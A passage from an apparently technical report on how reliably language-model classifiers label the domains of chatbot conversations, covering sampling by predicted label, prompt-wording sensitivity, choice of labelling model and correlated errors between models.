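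Medicine has the weakest evidence of the three. Baek and colleagues excluded healthcare, and OpenAI's taxonomy has no medical category. Its closest category covers health, fitness, beauty and self-care, and includes the sample message "How to do my eyebrows." The taxonomy puts a sample question about recent breakthroughs in cancer research under specific information. Medical questions therefore fall on both sides of the boundary between Practical Guidance and Seeking Information, where GPT-5-mini made most of its mistakes. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella mention questions about symptoms as an example of both categories.

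*What's Up, Doc?* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to assign a medical specialty to each conversation in the HealthChat-11K dataset and to label what users were doing in each message. An expert read ten examples of each label and found at least eight correct every time. For a label with eight correct, the 95% interval for precision is 49% to 94%, so the label could still be wrong almost half the time. The check included only health conversations, so it doesn't measure how often a general classifier misses medical questions or mistakes other questions for medical ones.

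### The "Other" category

A residual category such as "Other" has no subject of its own, so the model can choose it only by ruling out every other domain. People find this hard too. In the audit by Baek and colleagues, the first annotator put 15 requests in "Other" and the second put 9.

Most of the requests wrongly labelled "Other" were creative and media requests. Of the 14 requests that the model put in "Other", the first annotator assigned six to creative and media and only two to any other named group. Across the full collection of 16,447 requests, the model labelled 1,935 as "Other" and 1,015 as creative and media. If six in 14 is typical, about 830 of those labelled "Other" were creative requests, nearly as many as the model labelled creative and media. A report based on these labels would greatly understate how common creative requests are, while the relational group would lose few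 or no requests to "Other".

OpenAI wrote in its prompt that "other" should be "pretty rare". Yan and colleagues reused that prompt almost word for word, but Other/Unknown made up 19.0% of messages on average across the five chatbots and 25.5% for Claude. They suggest that people bring Claude complex requests that fit no single category. The labelling model may also be a reason. The researchers used a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, which may have assigned the residual labels to difficult messages. Biswas and Lin found 85% precision for the same topic with a much larger model, which is some evidence that a residual category can work better than it did in the audit by Baek and colleagues.

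### Rare domains

A classifier can do badly on rare domains with little effect on its overall accuracy. The one Yan and colleagues used had 82.0% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 76.9%. Accuracy weights every message equally and macro-F1 weights every category equally, so the lower macro-F1 suggests that the classifier did worse on rare categories than on common ones. But with 24 categories and 100 messages, one or two messages could account for the whole gap. If a category has only one message and the classifier misses it, that category's F1 is zero, which lowers macro-F1 by about four points but accuracy by only one.

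Suppose that 200 of 10,000 conversations are truly about emotional support. The classifier finds 90% of them but wrongly assigns 1% of the others to that domain.

| | Classifier: emotional support | Classifier: another domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference: emotional support** | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| **Reference: another domain** | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

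The classifier labels 278 conversations as emotional support, and 180 of those labels are correct, a precision of 65%. It puts the domain's share at 2.78% when the true share is 2%, an overstatement of 39%. Yet its overall accuracy is 98.8%, barely above the 98.0% that a classifier would score if it never used the label.

The reported share depends on both kinds of error:

labelled share = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

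The count would be correct if 20 false positives offset the 20 missed conversations, which would require a false-positive rate of 0.2% instead of 1%. At the original error rates, if emotional support made up 20% of conversations, the classifier would report 18.8%, an underestimate with a relative error of 6%. A classifier with similar error rates in every domain therefore tends to overstate the size of rare domains and understate that of common ones.

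A small random sample cannot detect this. OpenAI's 149 messages would be expected to include only about three relationship messages, with a 6% chance of including none. A classifier with the error rates in the example would give the label to about four of the 149. If three of those four were right, the 95% interval for precision would run from 30% to 95%. OpenAI's validation scores would therefore have looked much the same whether its classifier overstated the category by 39% or not at all.

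### Sampling by predicted label

Researchers can solve this by running the classifier first and then having people check a fixed number of conversations from each label. In the example, a researcher who wants 100 conversations labelled "emotional support" can take them from the 278. To get 100 from a random sample, annotators would have to read about 3,600 conversations. The table shows how closely a domain's precision can be estimated from different numbers of checked conversations.

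| Checked with this label | 95% interval if 65% are right | 95% interval if 90% are right | Random sample needed to find as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43% to 82% | 70% to 97% | 720 |
| 100 | 55% to 74% | 83% to 94% | 3,600 |
| 400 | 60% to 70% | 87% to 93% | 14,400 |

With 20 conversations, the two intervals overlap, so a poor label could be mistaken for a good one. About 100 conversations per domain are enough to tell them apart, which would mean reading 900 conversations for the nine domains in Anthropic's guidance study.

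Sensitivity is harder to measure, because the missed conversations are spread among the other labels. Biswas and Lin note that their audit cannot estimate it, since they checked only how often each label was right. To estimate sensitivity, annotators must name the correct domain for every conversation in a sample that covers every label. Even then, misses can be hard to find. In the example, there are 20 among 9,722 conversations, or about one in 490. A researcher who read 500 of these and found no misses could conclude only that there were probably fewer than 60 in total, so sensitivity could be anywhere above about 75%.

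A sample drawn by label also skews overall figures, because its mix of conversations differs from that of the full set. If the researcher in the example checked 100 conversations with the emotional support label and 100 without it, about 65 of the first group and nearly all of the second would be labeled correctly. That gives a raw accuracy of about 82%, although the true figure is 98.8%. Weighting each group by its share of all conversations, here 2.78% and 97.22%, corrects this.

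Researchers already use this method for other kinds of labels. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?* (2026) checked five topics of social media posts this way and weighted the results by how often each label occurred in the full collection. Precision ranged from 86.8% to 100%. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) tested whether a model could tell if ChatGPT had completed the user's task. Conversations labeled "not completed" were rare, so two researchers drew 300 conversations equally from the three labels. After weighting, they estimated that one of them would agree with the model on 72% of all conversations and the other on 81%.

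Baek and colleagues did not weight their F1 scores this way. They sampled about the same number of requests for each label, but in the full collection the model labelled 8,730 requests as personal decisions and only 622 as technical. Each of the 16 sampled requests labelled "personal decisions" therefore represents about 546 requests in the collection, and each technical one represents about 44.

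Weighting changes the result for the technical group. The first annotator considered 14 requests technical, and the model found 12 of them, a sensitivity of 86%. One of the two it missed was among the 16 requests it had labelled "personal decisions". After weighting, that single request represents about 546 missed technical requests, more than the roughly 533 that the model labelled correctly, and sensitivity falls to 46%. Without that request, it would be 86% again. Neither figure is trustworthy, both because one request has so much influence and because the researchers deliberately included many long, vague requests, which made up 30% of the sample but 11% of the collection.

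The relational group has the same weakness, although the model found all 13 requests that the first annotator labeled relational. None of the 16 "personal decisions" checked were relational, but with so few checked, up to 17% of that label could be, in which case the model would have found only about 56% of relational requests. The good scores for these two groups are therefore mainly evidence about precision. To measure sensitivity, annotators would need to read many more requests from the largest label. If they read 200 instead of 16, each would represent about 44 others, the same as in the technical group.

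## How much depends on the wording of the classifier prompt?

The classifier prompt can change the labels in two ways. It defines each domain, so changing the definitions should change the labels. A model may also change its labels when a researcher rewords a definition but keeps its meaning. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), a paper on text classification in social science, draws a related distinction between errors from incomplete definitions and errors in applying them. Comparing the model's labels with those of human annotators mainly catches errors in applying definitions. If the annotators work from the same incomplete definition as the model, their labels will agree with the model's and the comparison will not reveal the gap.

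### Medical questions in OpenAI's prompt

The topic prompt that Chatterji and colleagues used has no medical category, so medical messages are assigned to several others. The prompt's samples include a request for tips on reducing stress under health and self-care, "Im feeling worried" under relationships and personal reflection, and the question about cancer research under specific information. A message from a man who has found a lump could therefore be assigned to any of the three, depending on whether he asks how to stay calm, says he is frightened or asks what lumps usually are.

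As defined, several other categories could also include medical messages. A question about a photo of a rash fits image analysis, a request to work out a dose from a child's weight fits mathematical calculation, and a request to put a hospital letter into Spanish fits translation.

Suppose a developer uses the health category to estimate how often ChatGPT gets medical questions wrong. Of 1,000 medical messages, the classifier puts 600 in that category, and ChatGPT answers 30 of them badly. The classifier puts the other 400 in other categories, and ChatGPT answers 40 of those badly because they include the doses and the photos. The true failure rate is 7%. If the health category also contains 400 messages about beauty and fitness, and ChatGPT answers four of them badly, the developer will report 34 failures in 1,000. That is 3.4%, about half the true rate, even though every label follows the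 prompt.

*Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings to chatbot users, tried to get round this by keeping OpenAI's 24 categories and adding a second pass. The second pass split health into physical and mental health, how-to advice into legal and financial advice, and relationships into parental and family advice. The model could also answer "none". This separates a question about a sprained ankle from one about eyebrows, but it cannot recover conversations that the first pass put in other categories. The cancer question never reaches the second pass, and "Im feeling worried" reaches it only under relationships, where mental health is not an option.

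Anthropic's studies exclude many medical questions on purpose. In a random sample of 116,015 Claude conversations, Anthropic found in 2025 that 86% of the emotionally significant ones fitted at least one of its six affective types. The rest often involved requests for medical information, which the researchers had left out as information-seeking. The 2026 guidance study also excluded requests for facts. If a newly diagnosed woman asked only for the survival rate of her cancer, her question would probably count as specific information in OpenAI's study and would be missing from the main categories of both Anthropic studies. Each choice is reasonable for its own study, but a reader looking for medical use in all three would miss her question.

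### Conversations with several topics

A prompt also needs a rule for conversations that change subject. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her manager has given her project to a colleague, and asks how to raise it. In her next two messages, she asks for an email to the manager and then for advice on staying in line for promotion. In her fourth, she says she has barely slept for weeks and dreads opening her laptop. In her fifth, she asks for tips on reducing stress.

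| Rule | Used in | Likely result for this conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The last message decides | OpenAI's topic prompt | Health and self-care, if the fifth message is the last one shown to the model |
| The most prominent topic decides | Anthropic's 2026 guidance study | Career, or possibly health and wellness |
| All that apply | Anthropic's 2025 emotional study | Interpersonal advice, coaching, and psychotherapy or counselling |

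Under OpenAI's rule, the result depends on which of the five messages the researchers draw, since the model isn't given any later messages. The email would count as personal writing, and the message about not sleeping would probably count as relationships and personal reflection. Over many conversations, this gives a fair picture of what messages are about, but little information about what share of conversations involve burnout at any point.

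The rule in Anthropic's guidance study gives one label to the whole conversation. Most of the woman's messages concern work, which favours the career label, but someone could reasonably consider the burnout more prominent because it is more serious. The all-that-apply rule removes the need to choose. Anthropic adopted it in 2025 after its raters struggled with conversations much like this one.

The rule also affects per-domain rates. Suppose the assistant sided with the woman against her manager in its first reply and then handled the burnout well. Under the most-prominent rule, the conversation counts as sycophantic in one domain, which could be health. Under the all-that-apply rule, it counts as sycophantic in all three, including counselling, where the assistant did nothing wrong. Researchers could avoid this by labelling the domain of each message, but the behaviour classifier would then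 have to judge the reply to that same message.

When a prompt asks the classifier to choose every label that applies, the shares can add up to far more than 100%. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) labelled what users wanted done in three public collections of conversations. Five of its nine categories alone add up to 175% in WildChat, 152% in LMSYS and 233% in ShareGPT. Content generation appears in 77% of WildChat conversations and information retrieval in 34%, so at least a tenth of the conversations must contain both. That 34% is not comparable with a share from a study that allows only one label per conversation.

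Two studies can count labels differently even when they share a taxonomy. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reused OpenAI's topic definitions and prompt with GPT-5-mini, but they kept all the tied labels for a conversation and then normalised the topic shares.

The choice of rule matters more when more conversations have several topics. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations do. If the other 90% have only one, switching between two single-label rules can change at most about 10% of labels. That can still greatly change the measured share of a rare domain. If 2% of conversations are only about emotional support and another 3% combine it with something else, the domain's share is 5% under the all-that-apply rule and could be anything from 2% to 5% under a single-label rule.

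The 10% is also an average over all uses of Claude, and overlap is probably much more common in emotional conversations. The amount of overlap also depends on how finely topics are divided. The woman's first three messages could count as one topic, work, or as three.

### Pilots and forced answers

Anthropic's researchers changed their 2025 prompts considerably during the two pilot studies. They merged psychotherapy with counselling, allowed several labels, and added a screening question to exclude content creation. The first pilot sample had included many requests for fiction, sample assessment reports and advertisements for coaching businesses. Without the screen, an advertisement for a life coach could have counted as coaching.

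The examples in Anthropic's screening question also count writing a cover letter as content creation, but not getting help with a personal letter to a friend. OpenAI's prompt puts cover letters and birthday notes together under personal writing. A request for help with a letter to an estranged brother could therefore count as an emotional conversation in Anthropic's study, but would probably count as Writing in OpenAI's.

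A classifier has to give an answer if its prompt has no "none" option, and Anthropic warns in its August 2026 appendix that this matters most for questions about harm. A classifier asked what Claude did wrong in each conversation will produce a criticism even when Claude behaved well. Grouping and counting those criticisms makes problems look more common than they are. In its work with outside researchers, Anthropic removed all the results for one question from the University of Oxford's data because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made them misleading.

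OpenAI's topic prompt includes "other" and "unclear" as options, but its question about paid work allows only two answers. Chatterji and colleagues say they got similar qualitative results when they added "uncertain" as a third option. This is reassuring about the broad trend, but they do not say how many messages changed labels.

An experiment on news reports suggests how large the effect of wording can be. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) asked models whether each text described a protest and let them answer "indeterminate" when the text lacked a fact the definition required. With one political archive's definition, Google's Gemma 4 31B answered yes for 9.1% of texts and "indeterminate" for 63.2%. If the researchers had forced a yes or no, the share labeled as protests could have been anywhere from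 9.1% to 72.3%.

### Changing the definition and changing the words

Mamaev and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of a definition from the effect of its wording. They took 25 published definitions of six concepts, such as protest and hate speech, and had three models label the same texts using each one. They also paraphrased seven of the definitions twice, keeping the rules the same, so they could compare the disagreement between two definitions with the disagreement between two wordings of one definition.

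The table gives the range across the three models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5). The last column gives the largest difference between definitions in any one model's share of "yes" labels.

| Concept | Labels changed by a new definition | Labels changed by a paraphrase | Largest change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 40% to 47% | 6% to 12% | 63 points |
| Assassination | 40% to 54% | 12% to 15% | 45 points |
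| Terrorism | 22% to 41% | 11% to 14% | 24 points |
| Climate contrarianism | 20% to 30% | 8% to 12% | 19 points |
| Fake news | 14% to 61% | 5% to 22% | 3 points |
| Hate speech | 3% to 5% | 1% to 2% | 3 points |

Switching to a new definition changed more labels than paraphrasing did, for every concept and every model. The changes often made sense. For example, all three models labeled a demonstration by about a dozen people outside a high school as a protest when the definition required at least three participants, but not when it required at least 50, and their explanations all cited the minimum of 50. This is good evidence that recent models apply the definitions they are given, at least when the rules are explicit.

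These percentages cannot be applied to domain labels. The researchers chose the protest and assassination texts to include many borderline cases, and reused the assassination texts for terrorism, so those rates are probably higher than they would be in a random sample. None of the texts were conversations with an AI assistant, and neither were the short questions and political texts used in the other two detailed prompt experiments discussed below.

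The 61% for fake news is also misleading. Claude labelled the texts in batches of up to 50 and tended to give every text in a batch the same label. When the researchers reran one batch with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed. Classifying many conversations in a single prompt could cause the same problem.

### Flipped labels and shifted shares

Many labels can change without much change in a domain's share, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Mamaev and colleagues compared the 2021 and 2024 editions of a protest codebook, the later of which excludes labour strikes. Gemma changed 9.7% of its labels, and the share it labelled as protests fell by 7.3 points. Claude changed 20.3% of its labels, but its share fell by only 1.7 points.

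Claude applied the new rule, moving 309 texts from "yes" to "no" and only 14 the other way. That alone would have lowered the "yes" share by about nine points, but Claude must also have moved roughly 240 more texts from "indeterminate" to "yes" than the reverse, which offset most of the drop. Reporting only the share would have hidden nearly all of these changes. The set of conversations in a domain can change considerably while its size stays almost the same, and the domain's sycophancy rate could then change too.

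In rare categories, by contrast, a few changed labels can greatly change the category's share. A new definition of hate speech changed at most 5% of labels, the lowest rate of any concept, but Gemma found hate speech in about 2 of the 600 comments under one definition and 17 under another. OpenAI's category for relationships is about as rare, at 1.9% of messages. If a paraphrase of the prompt changed 5% of all labels, and just a tenth of those changes moved messages into this category while none moved messages out, its share would rise from 1.9% to 2.4%.

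Some of the labels that change when a prompt is paraphrased might have changed anyway, because models can give different answers to an identical prompt. When Mamaev and colleagues had Claude repeat 182 labels with unchanged prompts, 8.2% came out differently. For assassination, the repeat changed 12.2% of labels and a paraphrase changed 12.1%, so the new wording may have had no effect. For protest, the repeat changed 5.0% and a paraphrase changed 12.0%, so the wording probably did matter. A researcher who tests a reworded prompt should therefore also run the original twice.

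### When the prompt gives little guidance

Wording made a much larger difference in an experiment with less detailed prompts. For *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 versions of an instruction to sort 500 short questions by the type of answer they call for: a number, a location, a person, a description, an entity or an abbreviation. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% across the versions. On average, two versions gave the same label to only 71% of questions.

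The best and worst versions both list the six types without defining them. The best tells the model to examine the question's meaning and identify the type of answer, while the worst asks what kind of answer someone would expect. Without definitions, the model has to infer the boundary between "entity" and "description", and small changes in wording seem to shift it. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) supports this explanation. Across three tasks and six models, prompts that spelled out the task and the possible labels gave more accurate and less variable results than minimal ones.

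OpenAI's topic prompt includes definitions and samples, so it is probably less sensitive to wording than Liu's. The labelling model may also matter. Liu's other model, Llama 3.1 8B, was less accurate and varied more, scoring between 39.2% and 75.6%. Yan and colleagues used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. OpenAI's more detailed prompt should have helped that model, but Yan and colleagues' results would be more convincing if they had tried a second wording.

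Liu addresses this by running several wordings and taking the most common label. With ten wordings per vote, agreement between votes rose to about 95%. This figure is probably too high. If Liu drew the sets of ten from the same 20 prompts, any two sets would share five prompts on average and would agree more often for that reason alone. Voting also takes ten times as many model calls, and it cannot fix a mistake that most of the wordings share, such as putting cancer research under specific information.

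### Names, examples and order

A model may also rely on the name of a category more than on its definition. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this by shuffling definitions among names, so that the definition of a march might appear under "rally". When classifying news reports of protests, Mistral 7B followed the shuffled definitions 11% of the time and kept to the original meaning of the names 56% of the time. Fine-tuning improved models' accuracy on the normal task but also made them keep to the original meanings more often.

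This seems to conflict with the results of Mamaev and colleagues, but the tests were different. Mishra and colleagues tested whether small, older models would follow definitions that contradicted the category names. Mamaev and colleagues tested whether newer models would follow definitions that were stricter or looser than the names suggest, which is closer to what a domain taxonomy requires. Names should therefore fit their definitions. If "relationships" is meant to include disputes with colleagues, a model might overlook them because of the name, and "relationships, including at work" would be safer.

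Changing the examples in a prompt can also change the labels a model assigns. When Mishra and colleagues kept the same example texts but swapped their labels, the models' predictions moved towards the swapped labels. The sample messages in OpenAI's prompt may therefore matter as much as its one-line definitions. The definition of the health category includes "information on physical health", which could cover cancer research, but the sample question about cancer research is labelled as specific information. Similarly, "what should I do for my 10th anniversary?" is under relationships, while a very similar request in Spanish for anniversary gift ideas is under creative ideation. Replacing either sample could change how the model labels all messages about anniversaries.

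The order of the options may also affect the labels. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) found that three Llama models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, changed some of their labels when the options appeared in a different order. Anthropic's 2025 prompt listed the affective types in a random order for each conversation. This prevents the same category from benefiting every time, though order can still affect individual labels. OpenAI's published prompt lists its categories in a fixed order.

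Better instructions help, but perhaps not by much. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 64 prompt variants and found that explicit classification rules raised agreement with humans the most, but only by about 0.03. Models often changed their labels on the same texts that humans found ambiguous. More rules can settle such cases. For example, the guide by Baek and colleagues puts a question about a Python concept under programming, but a question about how to become a data scientist under skill learning.

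Testing several wordings needs no human labels, so a company can do it on private conversations without anyone reading them. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) used at least five wordings for each task, some of them written by another model. If the share of conversations classified as medical stayed between 1.8% and 2.0% across five wordings, phrasing would be little cause for concern, though all five might still miss the same medical questions.

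## How much depends on which model does the labelling?

Companies use different models to label their users' conversations. Anthropic used Claude to match conversations to tasks in the US Department of Labor's database, Microsoft used GPT-4o for Copilot conversations, and OpenAI used GPT-5-mini, according to a comparison in *Where can AI be used?* (2026). The companies also reported their results at different levels of detail. If an activity looks more common on Claude than on ChatGPT, the cause could be the users, the level of detail or the labelling model.

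Studies that share a taxonomy can still get different results. OpenAI's largest topic was Practical Guidance, at about 29%. Yan and colleagues used the same topics, but their largest was Seeking Information, at an average of 39.6% across five chatbots. People who share conversations publicly may ask for more facts. But GPT-5-mini also used Practical Guidance more often than OpenAI's annotators did, a tendency that Yan and colleagues' Llama model may not have shared. To separate the effect of the model from that of the users, several models would have to label the same texts.

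### Several models on the same texts

Kwon and Zou (2026) made the largest such comparison of subject labels in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* They gave sixteen models short openings with no topic, such as "Actually,", and had the models continue the text. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, labelled the subject of each of the 256,000 resulting texts. To test whether the choice of labelling model mattered, the researchers had Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash relabel a random 32,768 of them.

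| Labelling models | Same label |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.72% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.54% |
| All three | 63.29% |

These figures imply that exactly two of the three models agreed on about 28% of texts and that all three differed on about 8%.

The leading categories were much the same for all three labelling models. For example, each put more than half of the text written by the GPT-OSS models under mathematics or programming. Most disagreements were over whether to label a text medicine or biology, or computer science or mathematics. An explanation of how insulin works could reasonably be medicine or biology, and a Python program that solves a mathematical problem could be computer science or mathematics. The combined share of two overlapping categories is therefore more reliable than the share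 of either one.

The texts were model outputs, so the agreement rates may not carry over to user conversations. Real messages are often short and unclear, which could lower agreement. The models also named categories in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed taxonomy. Kwon and Zou merged variants such as "sport" and "sports" by hand, which raised agreement by about three points, and a fixed list would probably raise it further. They looked over about 200 of GPT-OSS's labels but did not calculate an error rate, so the table shows how often the models agreed, not how often they were right.

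Models still disagree when they are given fixed categories. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) had eight models apply shared lists of 19 to 27 codes to texts on themes such as employee engagement. On a scale read much like kappa, average agreement was about 0.71 among four Anthropic models and 0.68 among four models from other companies. Repeated runs of one model agreed more closely than different models did. The Anthropic models' slightly higher agreement is hard to interpret because an Anthropic model wrote the codes.

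Models can also have trouble with the same texts but label them differently. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes two models that sorted political texts by whether the speaker claimed credit for something, shared the credit or only described what happened. Both models had trouble separating these categories, but they differed in which category they wrongly chose. The instructions did not specify whether an achievement described as joint should count as credit for the speaker.

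Two models can be equally accurate and still report very different usage shares. Suppose 100 conversations each involve both work and marriage, and the reference labels put 50 under career and 50 under relationships. One model labels all 50 career conversations correctly but also puts 30 of the relationship conversations under career. A second model makes the opposite mistake equally often. Both are 70% accurate, but the first counts 20 relationship conversations and the second counts 80. A developer who chooses between them on accuracy alone would miss this difference, which their confusion matrices would show.

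### From changed labels to changed conclusions

Researchers often use labels to compare groups, for example to ask whether women discuss health with an assistant more often than men do. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often such comparisons lead to wrong conclusions. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, covering subjects such as topics, political stance and hate speech. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels using 199 prompts, at least five per task.

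The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. One example is whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels produced a significant difference that the human labels did not, failed to produce one that the human labels did, or produced one in the opposite direction.

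The table groups the models by size in billions of parameters (B). The overall rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels.

| Models | Wrong conclusions overall | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 50% | 26% to 31% | 53% to 59% | 16% |
| 1.5B to 4B | 38% to 46% | 27% to 33% | 38% to 50% | 8% to 13% |
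| 7B to 8B | 35% to 37% | 29% to 31% | 34% to 37% | 6% to 8% |
| 27B to 32B | 32% to 35% | 26% to 30% | 32% to 35% | 4% to 6% |
| 70B to 72B | 32% | 26% to 27% | 32% | 4% to 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 29% | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |

Labels from the 1B models were hardly better than random labels, which led to wrong conclusions 53% of the time. Labels from larger models led to fewer missed or reversed differences, but they produced false differences almost as often as labels from the smallest models did. Above about 30B parameters, model size made little difference to any of these error rates.

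Almost every conclusion depended on the choice of model and prompt. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt found a false one for 94.4% of hypotheses, and at least one correctly found none for 99.2%. The choice therefore changed the conclusion for at least 93.6% of these hypotheses. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination missed it for 98.1% of hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68.3%.

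These percentages are high partly because each task had at least 90 combinations, and a single odd result was enough to count. They measure how easily someone could find a desired answer by searching through the combinations. Even with only the seven best models, some combination produced a false difference for 69.7% of hypotheses. A researcher who picks one combination in good faith faces the risks in the table instead.

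The 31% may not carry over directly to domain labels. Part of it comes from the cut-off for significance, since two nearly identical results can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, and errors were most common near it. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so their texts were probably clearer than ordinary conversations. Their models all date from 2025 or earlier and do not include GPT-5-mini.

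The task also mattered more than the model. The error rate was as low as 5% for detecting humour, but above 65% for some models when sorting manifesto statements into 46 issues, one of the tasks most like applying a domain taxonomy. A regression explained about 15% of the variation in errors. Of that explained part, the task accounted for 21%, label accuracy for 8% and the choice of model for 2.5%. A better model is therefore worth using, but it may not be enough if the taxonomy is difficult to apply.

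Missed differences are what one would expect from ordinary mislabelling. If the classifier makes the same kinds of error in both groups, then:

labelled difference = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true difference

If a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% in both groups, the measured difference between them is three quarters of the true difference, which may be too small to reach significance. A false difference can appear when error rates vary between groups. Suppose 2% of messages in both English and Hindi are about relationships, but the model finds 90% of the English ones and only 60% of the Hindi ones. Even with no false positives, the measured shares would be 1.8% and 1.2%, and in a large sample that gap would be highly significant.

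### OpenAI's topics outside OpenAI

This problem can affect comparisons between countries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella made several in their study of donated ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They used only GPT-5-mini, with OpenAI's prompt, to assign the 24 topics. To save money, they labelled each conversation once, from its first five exchanges, instead of labelling single messages as OpenAI had. If a user began by discussing a CV and turned to burnout in the sixth exchange, the burnout would not affect the label.

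Each conversation received exactly one topic, so the study needed a rule for ties only for intent. GPT-5-mini labelled the intent of every user message, and the most frequent intent became the conversation's label. When two intents tied, the researchers kept both and normalised the shares.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella write that they validated every classifier against human labels, but their appendix gives results only for intent and for purpose (work, coursework or personal). On 194 conversations, kappa was 0.82 for purpose and 0.55 for intent. For intent, it ranged from 0.44 in Nigeria to 0.72 in Brazil. Each country had only about 50 conversations, so chance could explain that range. If the range is real, some differences between countries may come from the labels.

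For the topics, they instead compared their shares with OpenAI's. The shares were close, and Practical Guidance was again the largest, at about 29%. This is weak evidence that the labels are right, because the same model and prompt produced both sets. If GPT-5-mini overuses Practical Guidance, it probably did so in both. There was also little reason to expect a match, since the donors were paid online workers in four countries and two thirds of them were men.

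The researchers also grouped the conversations without a fixed taxonomy. They used a Google embedding model, which turns each text into numbers that can be compared for similarity. GPT-4o mini drafted names for the groups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them, and the researchers reviewed the result. They used different models partly so that none would grade its own labels. Health and wellness was the largest group in both India (8.0% of conversations) and Brazil (9.2%). OpenAI's taxonomy could not have shown this because it splits medical questions across several topics.

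This second method tests the taxonomy more than it tests GPT-5-mini, because the categories changed along with the models. A direct test would have another company's model apply the same 24 topics to a few thousand of the same conversations. The researchers plan to give academics access to part of the text, so someone else could still run the direct test.

### When models agree and are wrong

Even if a second model agreed with GPT-5-mini, both could be wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often models give the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly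 ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. Two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than other pairs did, by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced any connection.

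Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make the models look worse than they are. Domain classifiers could also look worse than they are if the reference labels are wrong or the taxonomy is unclear. *When F1 Is Not Enough* reports that different models often mislabelled the same documents, and it attributes this to the instructions or the reference labels.

A majority vote among models is more accurate than the individual models only if their mistakes differ. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of questions, at least one model answered correctly.

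The exact rates will differ for domain labels, because they depend on a definition, whereas a legal question has an answer that a better-informed model can know. Forecasting is a more doubtful comparison, because all forecasters look wrong together when something unlikely happens, and labelling a conversation involves no such surprise. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

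Voting can still remove mistakes that only one model makes, which is why Kwon and Zou expect it to reduce labelling bias. In their comparison, Claude and Gemini outvoted GPT-OSS on about 8% of texts, and GPT-OSS's labels were probably wrong on some of them.

Shared errors also mislead a developer who uses one model's labels as the reference for another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of conversations, the judge is right on 85%, and both are wrong on 12%. If they give the same wrong label 60% of the time when both are wrong, the classifier will match the judge on about 84% of conversations. If their errors were independent, it would match on only about 70%. The developer cannot tell from the match rate alone whether it is above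 or below the classifier's true accuracy.

Agreement between models is even harder to interpret when they consult each other. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 worked out shared guidelines for finding an assistant's failures in WildChat conversations, and their agreement was extremely high. This suggests that both models could follow the guidelines. But if both started with a wrong definition of failure, it could have become part of the guidelines and raised agreement too.

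Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, because it often marks texts that people find difficult. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, experts labelled the ten texts on which models disagreed most and the ten on which they disagreed least. The experts agreed with one another 60% of the time on the first group and 93% on the second. The difference is large, though the sample was only twenty texts.

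*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) turns this into a way of deciding where experts should spend their time. Several models label each text, and the researcher calculates how evenly their votes are spread:

disagreement = −Σ *p* ln *p* ÷ ln *n*

Here *n* is the number of models, *p* is the proportion that chose a given label, and the sum runs over the labels chosen. The result is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they all differ. A split of two to one gives 0.58. Averaging this value over the texts that received a given label, with more weight for texts where more models chose that label, shows which domains the models disagree about most.

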